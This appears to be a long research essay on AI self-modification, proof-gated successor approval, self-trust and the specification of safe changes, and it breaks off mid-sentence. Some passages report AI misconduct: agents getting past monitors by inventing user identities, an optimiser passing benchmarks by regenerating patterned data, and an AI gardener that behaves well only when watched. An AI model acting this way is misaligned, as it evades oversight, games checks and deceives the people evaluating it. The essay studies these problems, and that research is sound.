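### Trust by probability

Paul Christiano and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid the trouble that certainty may cause, by replacing proofs with probabilities that logical statements are true. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this approach ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

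Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which the price of a statement is its probability. It requires that no strategy simple and fast enough to compute can exploit the market without limit. This is weaker than the traditional test of rational belief, which requires that no bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is sure to take your money. The traditional test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has worked out more consequences than you have can always win. Prices that meet the weaker test are also sensible for many statements about the market's own future prices.

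In 2025, Demski and colleagues proved theorems about when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to rewrite itself. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not rather modify that version, and that a property "tiles" if it persists through such trust. They do not yet build on logical induction, though they hope to.

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current observation. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how its code works. An agent that can choose any behaviour directly then gains nothing by rewriting itself to produce that behaviour. The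 theorem is easy because the agent decides everything in advance, but a parent cannot do this for a successor smarter than itself.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory in between but telling it which attempt this is. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red. One theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out this kind of trap by assumption, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying for that reason. A further theorem has the agent reason about its own way of deciding, and needs five assumptions:

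- Fine-grained fairness. A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as an outwardly identical action without the modification, given that the agent will later do what the modification would have forced.
- Limited self-modification. Each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- Faith in joint argmax. The agent values "whatever turns out to be the best choice" at least as highly as the best choice itself.
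- Action coordination. The later action that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with a good action now.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure. The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action maximises its expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.

From these it follows that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Most of the difficulty sits in faith in joint argmax, "argmax" being the mathematician's word for the choice that yields the maximum. With a for the action now, b for the later action and u for utility, it requires roughly

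max over a of E[u | a, and b is whichever action comes out best] ≥ max over a and b of E[u | a, b].

On the right, the agent considers each pair of actions by name, while on the left it knows only how it will choose b. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it comes close to making the agent predict its own future choices. A waterworks program would need to know how well it will handle the next drought before it has worked out what to do.

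*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing the left-hand side to fall short by some amount ε. The agent's preference for modifying itself is then at most ε, because the later steps of the proof do not magnify the error. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper shows that the average shortfall tends to zero under further conditions on what the agent learns. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof gate is supposed to give, because single rounds can still go badly even when the average tends to zero.

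The new result has three versions, all with limitations. The first assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The second drops that assumption but may leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. The third requires the agent to keep trying every relevant combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. If draining the reservoir is one of those actions, the program has to keep draining it occasionally. All three versions still let a modification change only one response. They also assume that the modified agent keeps using the same system of probabilities, and do not settle what happens when a successor has its own.

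A more basic problem for a proof gate is that these theorems show an agent has no reason to change itself. That doesn't help the agent recognise a better successor, and the gate needs grounds to approve one.

### Proof checkers that replace themselves

Milawa, a proof checker that Jared Davis developed, accepts replacements for itself. Its core, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, accepts only proofs written in very small steps. To install a new checker that takes larger steps, a user must give the current one a proof that the new checker accepts only what was already provable. Milawa builds itself up through eleven levels this way. The higher levels accept in one step what would take the core a long derivation, such as a series of algebraic simplifications.

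Fallenstein and Kumar describe this condition as conservative. In symbols it is

□new φ → □old φ,

so both sides are about provability and the forbidden step from □φ to φ never comes up. Milawa can therefore approve a new proof checker, and that checker can approve another, without large cardinals or nonstandard numbers. The price is that Milawa never proves anything that its first version could not have proved in principle. The proofs only get shorter. Nor does the procedure give any reason to believe the first version. For that, Magnus Myreen and Davis used a different system, HOL4, to prove Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it.

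Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would require a proof that the new checker is sound, whether or not it accepts more than the old one. This system could become stronger, but it would need assumptions like the large cardinals above.

Other projects use a proof checker to verify a checker for the same logic. HOL Light has a core of only about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed though imperfect model of that core, which left out its mechanisms for definitions. Because of Gödel's second theorem, anyone who attempts this must either leave out part of the logic or add an assumption.

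MetaCoq, which verifies a checker for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) in Coq, takes as an axiom that every computation in Coq's logic terminates, which implies that the logic is consistent. Lean4Lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean, and its developer, Mario Carneiro, aims to prove that the code follows Lean's logic faithfully. Such a proof would rule out programming errors in the checker, but proving the logic consistent would still require an assumption from outside Lean. Lean's developers already list Lean4Lean among several independently written kernels, whose differing results expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

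Neither project has a gate that installs successors. Both show what it takes to justify one fixed checker, whereas Milawa shows how to pass on an existing justification.

### A tower with a gate at every level

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) applies the proof gate to a programming language that can change its own rules. The system is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. At each level, the rule for applying a function to its arguments is data that a program below can request to change. Languages like this date from the 1980s and were notoriously hard to reason about, because any program might change what programs mean.

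Amin puts a gate at each boundary between levels. A person, a search procedure or a language model can submit a change with a proof written in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds to what the language can do without altering what it already did.

In this language (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no meaning at first, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number in first position multiply whatever follows, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. Everything that worked before, including (+ 1 2), still gives the same result, so a proof of conservative extension exists and the gate admits the change. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. That would make (+ 1 2) give 6, so no such proof is possible and the gate rejects the change.

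The condition a gate applies can also be changed, but only through the gate one level up. Each level can govern the one below it and none governs itself, which resembles the descending theories in reverse.

A related project of Amin's, *lean-grey*, shows what this arrangement depends on. Its main theorem covers programs that change the rules, or the gates' conditions, at any depth, and guarantees that the tower remains a conservative extension of what it was. The theorem assumes that every current condition, and every condition a program could replace it with, admits only conservative changes. A second theorem shows that this assumption is needed, because if a gate's condition is "accept everything", a program can install a rule that overwrites basic operations with 0. One of the project's demonstrations replaces a "reject everything" condition with "accept everything" from one level up,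 then installs the multiplication rule. That change is harmless, but the main theorem no longer covers the tower.

So a tower of gates still requires trust at the start. The *lean-grey* documentation conjectures that no program inside the tower could verify the assumption for itself. This is unproved because the formalisation does not yet define what a program can verify.

The companion program *climber* goes further than Milawa by letting a logic grow stronger. Its starting theory, T₀, is a small propositional logic with statements, "if … then" and a symbol for falsehood. A proposer offers a new axiom scheme, a pattern that stands for infinitely many axioms, with a Lean proof that every instance of it is true. If the proof checks, the program adds the scheme to the theory. A general theorem in Lean guarantees that a theory built this way proves only true statements, however many schemes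 are added. A language model can make the proposals, since a bad one fails the check.

One admitted scheme is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is valid in classical logic. T₀ cannot derive it. *climber* shows this with an interpretation that has three truth values, in which everything T₀ proves gets the top value but Peirce's law can get the middle one. Adding the law therefore makes the system stronger while keeping it sound.

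Another admitted scheme bears directly on self-trust. It is

"T₀ proves φ" → φ,

and the Lean proof that comes with it is the proof that T₀ is sound. The enlarged theory then proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ cannot do. This is one rung of the ladder of descending theories, climbed from below with every step machine-checked.

It is a small rung. T₀ has no numbers and no rules for the symbol that stands for "T₀ proves", so it can't prove its own consistency simply because it can't prove anything useful about proofs. Gödel's theorem is about theories that can reason about proofs in detail and still fail. The enlarged theory provides a guarantee for T₀, but not for itself. The documentation describes *climber* as a one-rung skeleton and estimates that letting it refer to proofs at higher levels would take about 50 more lines of code. Even with more rungs, trust would still rest on Lean,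 because every soundness proof is a proof in Lean, which stays fixed while the inner theory grows. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot certify a theory as strong as itself.

Working systems have obtained self-trust in two ways. *climber* relies on a fixed outer theory, as does Fallenstein and Kumar's approach using large cardinals, while Milawa relies on a proof that the new checker accepts nothing new. The second way demands much less, so it is tempting to use it for every kind of successor.

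### Why "provable before" is not "safe"

A proof checker only judges proofs, so a new version of Milawa that rejected everything would be useless but harmless. It would still satisfy the condition that whatever it accepts was provable before. A waterworks program that never gave a command would pass a test of the same form, but the reservoir could overflow in wet weather.

Suppose the gate applies Milawa's condition to a proving successor that gives commands. The parent can show that whenever the successor proves a command safe, the parent's own theory proves it too. If both use the same theory, this follows immediately. But the parent still cannot conclude that the command is safe. The engineers can, because they trust the theory from outside, as they did when they installed the first program. They might therefore reasonably tell the gate to accept a successor on these terms. The gate would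 then certify that the successor is as strict as its parent, which makes the successor safe only if the parent's standard was good enough.

A standard that was good enough for the parent may not be good enough for its successor, because "provable" sets no limit on how long a proof takes to find. Suppose the formal description of the waterworks omits a weak section of pipe, and some odd sequence of valve settings would burst it while meeting every written condition. The old program could in principle have proved that sequence acceptable, but its search was too slow to find the proof in a hundred years. A successor with the same theory and a better search finds the proof in an afternoon and uses the sequence to save electricity, although every command it gives was already provable in the parent's theory.

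Amin's condition constrains behaviour more directly, since a conservative extension must leave existing results unchanged. But it doesn't restrict what a successor does where there was no result. In the tower, (2 3 4) had no meaning, so the gate would have admitted either a rule that added the numbers or one that multiplied them. Suppose the old waterworks program has no rule for two level sensors that contradict each other, and stops and calls an engineer. If the gate counts that as giving no answer, a successor that opens the floodgates instead is a conservative extension.

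## Can ordinary reasoning replace a proof of self-trust?

The constructions in the last section are all meant to provide a formal reason to trust a successor. Several researchers doubt that a capable system would need one. People learn new skills, revise their opinions and train their own replacements without proving anything about their logic, and a machine might judge its successor in the same informal way.

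### The exchange between Steinhardt and Fallenstein

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, put this doubt to Benja Fallenstein in an online discussion in 2013. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour well enough, and asked why an AI should find it harder. Engineers also prove facts about programs every day, even though no method can decide such questions for every program.

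Steinhardt also suggested how a machine could avoid that limit. The machine decides which successor to build, so it can pick one that is easy to verify instead of having to judge an arbitrary one. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that could happen under the new program. The list may also include moves that never happen. A computer then only has to search this finite list for a sequence of moves that leads to a bad region.

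The infinitely many possible water levels in the waterworks can be grouped into three regions: at or below eight metres, above eight and up to nine, and above nine. Under the fixed controller's rule, which switches the pump off above eight metres, the water can move between the lower two regions but cannot move from either into the top one.

Fallenstein replied that the Löbian obstacle arises only when a machine tries to approve its successors by proof, and has nothing to do with undecidability. Nobody at MIRI thought that program analysis was impossible. When Steinhardt proposed admitting only changes that come with a safety proof, Fallenstein answered that MIRI's research had started from that design. Steinhardt could argue from outside that the design was trustworthy, but the machine cannot use the same argument about its successor.

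I think Fallenstein's better reply is about distant successors. Suppose each program builds the next, in a chain of a million programs. The Vingean principle implies that the first program cannot work out in detail what the millionth will do. It can only argue that the millionth is safe because the program before it builds only safe programs, which is true because the program before that builds only programs that do so, and so on back to the start. Every step in this argument relies on some later program reasoning correctly.

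A finite map cannot supply those links, but it can sometimes make them unnecessary. Suppose a fixed guard sits between the successor and the pump and cuts the power when the water rises above eight metres, whatever the successor commands. The same map then covers every possible successor, and nobody has to trust its proofs. But the guarantee extends only to what the guard can enforce, which includes keeping the tank from overflowing but not making a successor run the town's water supply well.

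To show where they still disagreed, Fallenstein imagined a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain that rewrites itself through billions of small changes, checking each by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either break, end up with different values, or realize how much confidence each change required and give up on most of them. Only machine-checked proof seemed able to provide that much confidence. Steinhardt thought it likely that some more human-like form of reasoning would be safe enough and would also avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had no concrete system that ran into the obstacle, and Fallenstein answered that nobody could yet write down any self-rewriting general AI, with or without the obstacle.

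### The successor as one more fact

In that discussion, Christiano partly agreed with Fallenstein, because no formal framework yet captured the ordinary thought that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an undated blog essay from the mid-2010s, Christiano still finds such questions interesting but doubts that they matter much for safety.

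In the essay, Christiano imagines an agent that shares our preferences and estimates quantities as well as we do. When the agent considers building a successor, it can estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it, just as it would estimate next year's rainfall. If its estimates do not predictably run too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight without any special theory of self-trust. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can leave it to the AI afterwards.

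On this view, self-trust comes from experience. People don't assume as an axiom that their own judgement is reliable; they rely on it to the extent that it has worked for them. Christiano suggests that a machine should treat its own conclusions like a wise colleague's opinion, as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn. This also makes self-reference less of a problem. For example, an agent might give a probability of 49% to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%." If it notices that it has done so, it has learned something new and can change its mind.

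Some people worry that if designers leave out a valid way of reasoning, every successor will lack it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He worries most about self-concealing errors, where a successor behaves almost as intended but subtly pursues something else. He thinks avoiding these should be much easier than avoiding all bugs, and proposes that older versions watch newer ones at work.

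The argument depends heavily on its opening assumption that the agent already shares our preferences. That means somebody has already closed the specification gap, so we cannot learn from the essay how hard that gap is to close. Calibration is also difficult to establish for the events that matter most. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days with a 70% forecast, but we have no such record for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

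Ordinary reasoning can also stop an AI from approving a successor. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself has similar reasons to people for fearing more capable systems, including its own successors. It will probably hold back unless it fails to recognise the danger or has already worked out how to keep its successor's goals in line with its own. Christiano's calibrated agent would also refuse if its honest estimate of a successor were unfavourable. Its refusal would depend on what it believed about that successor, whereas Löb's theorem can prevent a proof gate from approving a successor even when nothing counts against it.

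### Ten changes or a billion

Fallenstein and Christiano also had very different numbers of changes in mind. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview from August 2013, Fallenstein speaks of billions of rewrites and says that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. If each of n changes fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

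1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to n × p when that product is small. The results for ten changes and for a billion are far apart:

| Failure rate per change | Total risk over ten changes | Total risk over a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1% | practically certain failure |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | about 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 billion | about 1% |

For a total risk of 1%, a system that makes ten changes can tolerate a failure rate of about one in 1,000 per change, which is 100 million times the rate a system that makes a billion changes can tolerate. This difference affects what kind of evidence could be enough. About 3,000 representative trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The same confidence that it is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion trials.

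Christiano argues that the small number is the realistic one. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's capability by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the system can redo the original safety work better than its designers did. At the same rate, a thousandfold improvement takes 27 changes and a millionfold improvement 53. Saving up small improvements until they amount to 30% slows the system by less than a quarter, because while it waits it always works at more than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had.

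But bundling alone does not lower the total risk. Suppose a billion small edits each carry an independent risk of one in 100 billion, and the system installs them in ten bundles of 100 million. Each bundle has a risk of about one in 1,000, so the total is still 1%. Bundling helps if the system can test a bundle more thoroughly than each edit, or if it gets the same improvement from fewer edits. Christiano expects thorough checks to be feasible, and adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated.

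The chance of at least one failure can be much lower when failures are correlated. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the method for designing changes has a flaw that ruins every change, and that otherwise they all succeed. Each change then has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and so does the whole series, whether it contains ten changes or a billion. In general, if each of n changes fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure lies between p, when all the failures coincide, and n × p, when no two happen together.

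But Christiano also relies on some failures being uncorrelated, because he expects that several supervisory systems will not fail in the same unforeseen situation. If three supervisors each miss one bad change in 100 and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a million. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss the same one in 100. A designer therefore wants failures to be correlated across changes but not across supervisors, which may be hard to arrange when the same methods produce both the changes and the supervisors.

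Steinhardt proposed a different way to control a long series of changes, using what mathematicians call a martingale. Each version of the system gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means irreversible catastrophe. The system may change only if its expected score afterwards is at least as high as before. A system that starts at 0.99 then has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. Its average future score never drops below 0.99, and since no score exceeds 1, at least 99% of the possible futures must have a score above 0.

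This rule limits the total risk across all changes. A change with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe must raise the score to about 0.995 if it succeeds, which leaves half of the original 1% for later changes. Fallenstein considered this more a restatement of the aim than a solution, since nobody knew how to compute such a score for an AI. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein grants that a martingale allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances but says most rewrites would still have to be extremely safe.

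Part of Fallenstein's case applies to ten changes as well as to a billion. An early rewrite has to produce good results even after the system has become far more capable and works in conditions that nobody could simulate beforehand. Yudkowsky made the same point in an October 2013 discussion, published in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents stay the same, Yudkowsky would happily trust the next draw, but a system that has changed itself is more like a new barrel. The 3,000 trials above are therefore good evidence only if the future resembles them.

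### Demski's change of view

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, but not in how trust passes from one version of an agent to the next. Demski explains why in the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a late-2024 post inviting others to work on theorems about such trust. Results based on probability seem strong enough to Demski for this purpose, and their solutions seem less suspicious than those logicians have found. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value better describes what agents do.

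The remaining reason, in Demski's view, is that requiring a proof of safety for every action is a poor target. It would be better to prove some safety properties of the system as a whole, show that they persist under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. For the waterworks, this might mean proving that the yearly chance of an overflow stays below some small figure through every replacement, instead of proving that each valve command is safe.

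A reader asked whether the problem would become easier if one level of the learning system stayed fixed while the levels below it grew more powerful. Demski was doubtful about systems whose algorithms people do not understand, because they might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed outer level gives little assurance if something inside can work around it. The 2025 theorems in the last section continue Demski's programme but are no longer about an agent that relies only on proof.

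### What a proof gate can use

Much of this amounts to advice not to build a system that accepts only proofs. Human self-prediction, Christiano's calibrated estimates and Demski's expected values all apply to agents that are allowed to act on good evidence without a proof. The advice may well be right, but it does not show how a system that accepts only proofs could approve a successor.

Steinhardt's suggestion to choose successors that are easy to verify does work when a machine must approve its successors by proof. Christiano's arithmetic also works in that case, although he did not offer it for that purpose. If 53 large changes bring a millionfold improvement, a machine that starts at T₅₃ on the ladder of descending theories and uses its levels only for those changes has enough levels for all of them. It still has to prove everything else about each successor.

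Yudkowsky suggested another compromise in the October conversation, in which the parent proves theorems about the successor's reasoning rather than about the outside world. The parent might prove that the successor revises its beliefs by some approximation to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Löb's theorem does not prevent such a proof, because how the successor revises its beliefs is a fact about its code. People would then have to judge whether an agent that reasons this way is safe.

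Another option is to have a system's self-improvements checked by a small, fixed proof checker that the system cannot alter, as Pesce (2026) describes in *Delayed Neutrons*. Humans write the specification and sign every change to it. Automatic processes may make the tests stricter, but only a human may loosen them. No program has to show that its own logic is sound, and Pesce acknowledges that this avoids Löb's problem without solving it. The drawback is that the system can never take over the checking, however capable it becomes.

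### Who compares self-trust with specification?

Christiano thought stable self-improvement was a primary focus of MIRI's work, but MIRI's researchers made fairly modest claims for their results. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein calls the proof-based agent a toy model. A realistic AI might prove how its program behaves on an ideal computer and use probability for the rest, including the chance that a cosmic ray flips a transistor. Fallenstein hoped mainly for insights that would lead to further insights. One reason to expect such insights was that paradoxes like Löb's also arise in simple forms of probabilistic reasoning.

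MIRI's research agenda did not rank self-trust above specification either. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) name three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They list the Löbian obstacle as one of several open problems in building reliable agents. In a separate section on value specification, they consider it implausible, "if not impossible", to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and they call it "vital" to find a way for machines to learn what to value.

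Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics because researchers could make progress on them, few others were trying, and the work would help with safety in particular. They left out program verification, which they describe as absolutely crucial, because it already had a lively research community. How much space a problem gets in their agenda is thus a poor guide to its importance. In a footnote, they grant much of Christiano's argument, saying that an agent with perfect reasoning under uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They disagree with him mainly about whether to delegate the problem. Christiano would leave it to a human-level AI, while Soares and Fallenstein think it risky to delegate a crucial task before people understand exactly what it is.

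Yudkowsky made the closest thing to a direct comparison, and his ranking is the opposite of what many critics might expect. Steinhardt asked him whether building a safe AI came down to getting the "meta-utility function" right, the rule by which the AI works out its goals as it learns about the world. Yudkowsky expected that rule to take 10% of the work. The other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working throughout self-improvement. His reason was that a system with a mistaken belief, such as that objects fall upwards, soon learns otherwise from the world, whereas one with a damaged goal may notice nothing wrong. However, the 90% covers far more than Löb's theorem, and we can't infer from a share of the work which difficulty would stop a gate.

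Yet Yudkowsky's example of a failure that testing would miss involves a bad specification. An AI whose goal is to make people smile may make them happy while that is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it no longer has a reason to make people happy. Perfect self-trust would not prevent this, because each version would pass the same goal to the next.

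Steinhardt, by contrast, doubted in the same conversation that reflection was an acknowledged major problem in AI. Steinhardt agreed that the meta-utility function was "a pretty real problem", but expected commercial pressure to produce some progress on it. In the interview with Fallenstein, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, pointed out that people need many hours to write a correct formal specification of a complicated system. Fallenstein answered that future AIs would be cleverer and would not tire of turning their intuitions into long proofs. Those abilities would help much more with finding a proof than with deciding what it should establish.

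None of these remarks settles which gap is harder. Critics of self-trust research mostly discuss whether a good reasoner needs formal proof, while critics of formal specification mostly discuss whether anyone can write down the right condition. Any comparison therefore has to combine two largely separate arguments. Pesce's frozen checker is one way to combine them. It removes the need for self-trust, but people still have to write the specification, and a valid proof cannot protect them from what they forget to include.

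## What would a formal definition of a safe modification have to say?

Before a gate can check a proof, someone has to write down what the proof should establish. Researchers and engineers have suggested at least six kinds of condition. The easiest conditions to write compare the successor with the program it replaces.

### Doing what the old program did

The strictest condition is that the successor always gives the same output as the old program:

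for every input x, new(x) = old(x).

This formula allows the swap from bubble sort to merge sort and forbids any change in what the program returns. Nobody has to define safety, because the old program serves as the definition, but its faults become part of that definition. If the old program reads a frozen level sensor as an empty tank, the gate rejects a successor that corrects the mistake. The formula also covers only the output, so a successor that computes the right pump command an hour late still passes.

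A conservative extension has to match the old program only where the old program had an answer:

for every input x that the old program handles, new(x) = old(x).

This condition allows new abilities but still forbids corrections, and it doesn't constrain the successor in new situations, as the contradictory level sensors showed. But if stopping and calling an engineer counts as handling an input, the old program handles every input and the condition is the same as the first one. Whether it counts depends on what people want from the waterworks, so we can't settle it by logic.

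### Rules for every action

Another approach is to list what the successor may do:

for every situation s that can arise, and every action a that the successor takes in s, Allowed(s, a).

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples from business software: an agent may use only approved interfaces to other programs, and it must stay within a refund limit. No method can decide for every program whether it has such properties, but a gate can reject any program that comes without a proof that it does.

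But a rule of this kind allows every plan made of permitted steps, including harmful plans. An agent with a limit of $100 per refund can give away a million dollars in 10,000 refunds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on agents that carry out transactions for customers. Monitors blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another, such as making up user identities to get past a security check. This is one study, and some unsafe actions got through, so it can't tell us how well a fully proved rule would work. It does show that the number of blocked actions is a poor guide to how a task ends.

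A rule about the state of the world covers harmful combinations of actions, because it applies regardless of how the successor reached that state. The water tank is a good test of such a rule.

### Three attempts at a water tank

Let h(t) be the water level at hour t, as a percentage of the tank's capacity. The pump can add up to 10 percentage points an hour. The controller also operates the valve that lets water out to the town. The obvious safety condition is

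at every hour t, h(t) ≤ 100.

A controller that never pumps meets this condition, and the proof takes one line. Without pumping, the level can only fall, so a tank that starts at or below 100 stays there. The gate therefore approves the controller, even though it leaves the town without water.

The first repair adds a lower limit:

at every hour t, 20 ≤ h(t) ≤ 100.

Now the controller that never pumps fails as soon as the town has used enough water. But another controller can wait until the tank is half full, switch off the pump and shut the outlet valve. The level then stays at 50 forever, and the town still gets no water.

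The second repair brings in the town. If d(t) is the water the town demands and s(t) is the water it receives, the condition becomes

at every hour t, 20 ≤ h(t) ≤ 100 and s(t) = d(t).

Shutting the valve no longer satisfies the condition. But the condition is still too weak, because it leaves out where the water comes from, so the controller may draw on a polluted intake or pump the river dry. It is now also too strict. Suppose a large fire raises demand to 12 points an hour. Even with the pump at full power, a full tank loses 2 points an hour and reaches 20 after 40 hours. After that, no controller can meet the demand and keep the level from falling below 20. If the model allows for such a fire, no controller can be proved to meet the condition, and the gate refuses even the best one.

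The usual remedy is to add an assumption, such as "if demand never exceeds 10 points an hour, then ...". Good controllers can now satisfy the condition, but it no longer covers a fire, when the town needs its water most. If the controller can influence demand, it can also open enough hydrants to push demand above 10, after which nothing it does can violate the condition.

A program meets a condition vacuously when it satisfies the condition without achieving any of its purpose. *Loom in Lean* (2026), a proposal for a self-modifying agent whose changes must pass Lean's checker, gives the example of a memory search that obeys every rule about the memory by always returning nothing. As a safeguard, the paper proposes measuring how useful each change is in practice, but this brings back the noisy testing that proof was supposed to replace.

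People rarely make this mistake with each other. An operator told "don't let the tank overflow" will not leave it empty. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) points out that common sense fills such gaps in instructions to people, but anyone using automated analysis has to find and address them.

### Better results, the same goals, or little harm

Designers could instead try to write down what they want overall. The Gödel machine and Fallenstein and Soares's agent both do this with a condition on expected utility:

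E[u | successor] ≥ E[u | present program].

A successor that does nothing useful, such as the controller that never pumps, now scores badly. The condition allows any change that raises the average score and forbids any that lowers it. But it doesn't account for anything that u leaves out, and it can approve a change that carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose u measures money, and a successor has a 99.9% chance of saving the town $1 million and a 0.1% chance of causing a flood that costs $500 million. Its expected gain is $999,000 minus $500,000, or $499,000, so the gate approves it.

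The designer could make floods count for more, but would then have to decide how many days without water are as bad as one flood. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* against giving a powerful AI a utility function at all, because people have several independent aims that they cannot reduce to one another, and ethicists have proved impossibility theorems about attempts to combine such aims.

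Preservation of goals asks for less, since nobody has to show that the successor will do better:

for every outcome o, u_new(o) = u_old(o).

This definition allows a successor that plans better for the same goals and forbids one with different goals, even better ones. It doesn't address mistakes in the original goals. It also doesn't require competence, so a successor with the same goals would pass even if its map of the pipes were wrong.

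It's hard to see what u_new would refer to in a learned successor, because nobody wrote a utility function into its weights. Watching its behaviour may not reveal its goals either. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. One has come to think of beauty as imported tulips in hexagons, and it says so. The other wants a low-effort lawn, but it plants native flowers when it expects a visit and replaces them with grass afterwards. A gate that judged goals by observed behaviour could catch the first gardener and approve the second.

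Small differences can add up if a designer requires each successor's goals to be only nearly the same as its predecessor's, rather than identical. If each change may shift the goals by up to 1% on some scale, a hundred changes may shift them by up to 100%. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that a system which starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if each one has to score well on a fixed but unreliable measure of alignment, though they don't think this always happens.

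The last candidate limits risk directly:

P(the successor causes harm) ≤ ε,

where ε might be one in a million per year. This admits a successor with a tiny risk, which every real pump has. It forbids one with a larger risk however much good it would do, so the gamble with the $500 million flood fails. It leaves out the benefits, and it needs a definition of harm.

Suppose a town's reservoir is 60% full in spring and 40% full after a dry summer under the successor program. The old program would have left it at 10%, and the best possible program would have left it at 50%. The successor harmed the town if we compare the result with the spring level or with the best program, but not if we compare it with the old program. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, proposes a formal definition of harm that uses a causal model to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.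 The paper shows that no definition based only on what actually happened can identify the harmful action in every case. Under its definition, the designer must still choose which alternative to compare against. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls philosophers' attempts to define harm "a mess" and notes that the draft of the European Union's AI law used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

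### Three gaps, one of which a proof can close

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains failures like the water tank's with a single framework. A developer or an AI agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, which only approximate what people want, using a model that only approximates the program's real environment.

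The main example is a key-value store, a program that keeps values under names and returns them on request. An optimiser meant to speed one up reported about six times the original speed, and its version passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the new version stored only the pattern's starting point and regenerated the values when asked. The requirements omitted the rule that a store must keep whatever its users put in, and the model didn't account for real users' values, which don't follow such a pattern.

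The third gap arises when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements even within the model, perhaps because the tests missed a case.

| Gap in the framework | Where the mismatch lies | Corresponding term | Can a valid proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Between the written requirements and what people want | Specification gap | No |
| Model gap | Between the described environment and the real one | Model gap | No |
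| Evaluation gap | Between what the evaluator accepts and what meets the requirements in the model | With a proof gate, an error in the trusted base | Yes, if the trusted base is correct |

Self-trust is not in the table because Krentsel and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed while the program changes. Self-trust becomes a problem only when the successor comes with its own evaluator.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed. That would mean showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the people responsible would accept. They give three reasons why this isn't feasible:

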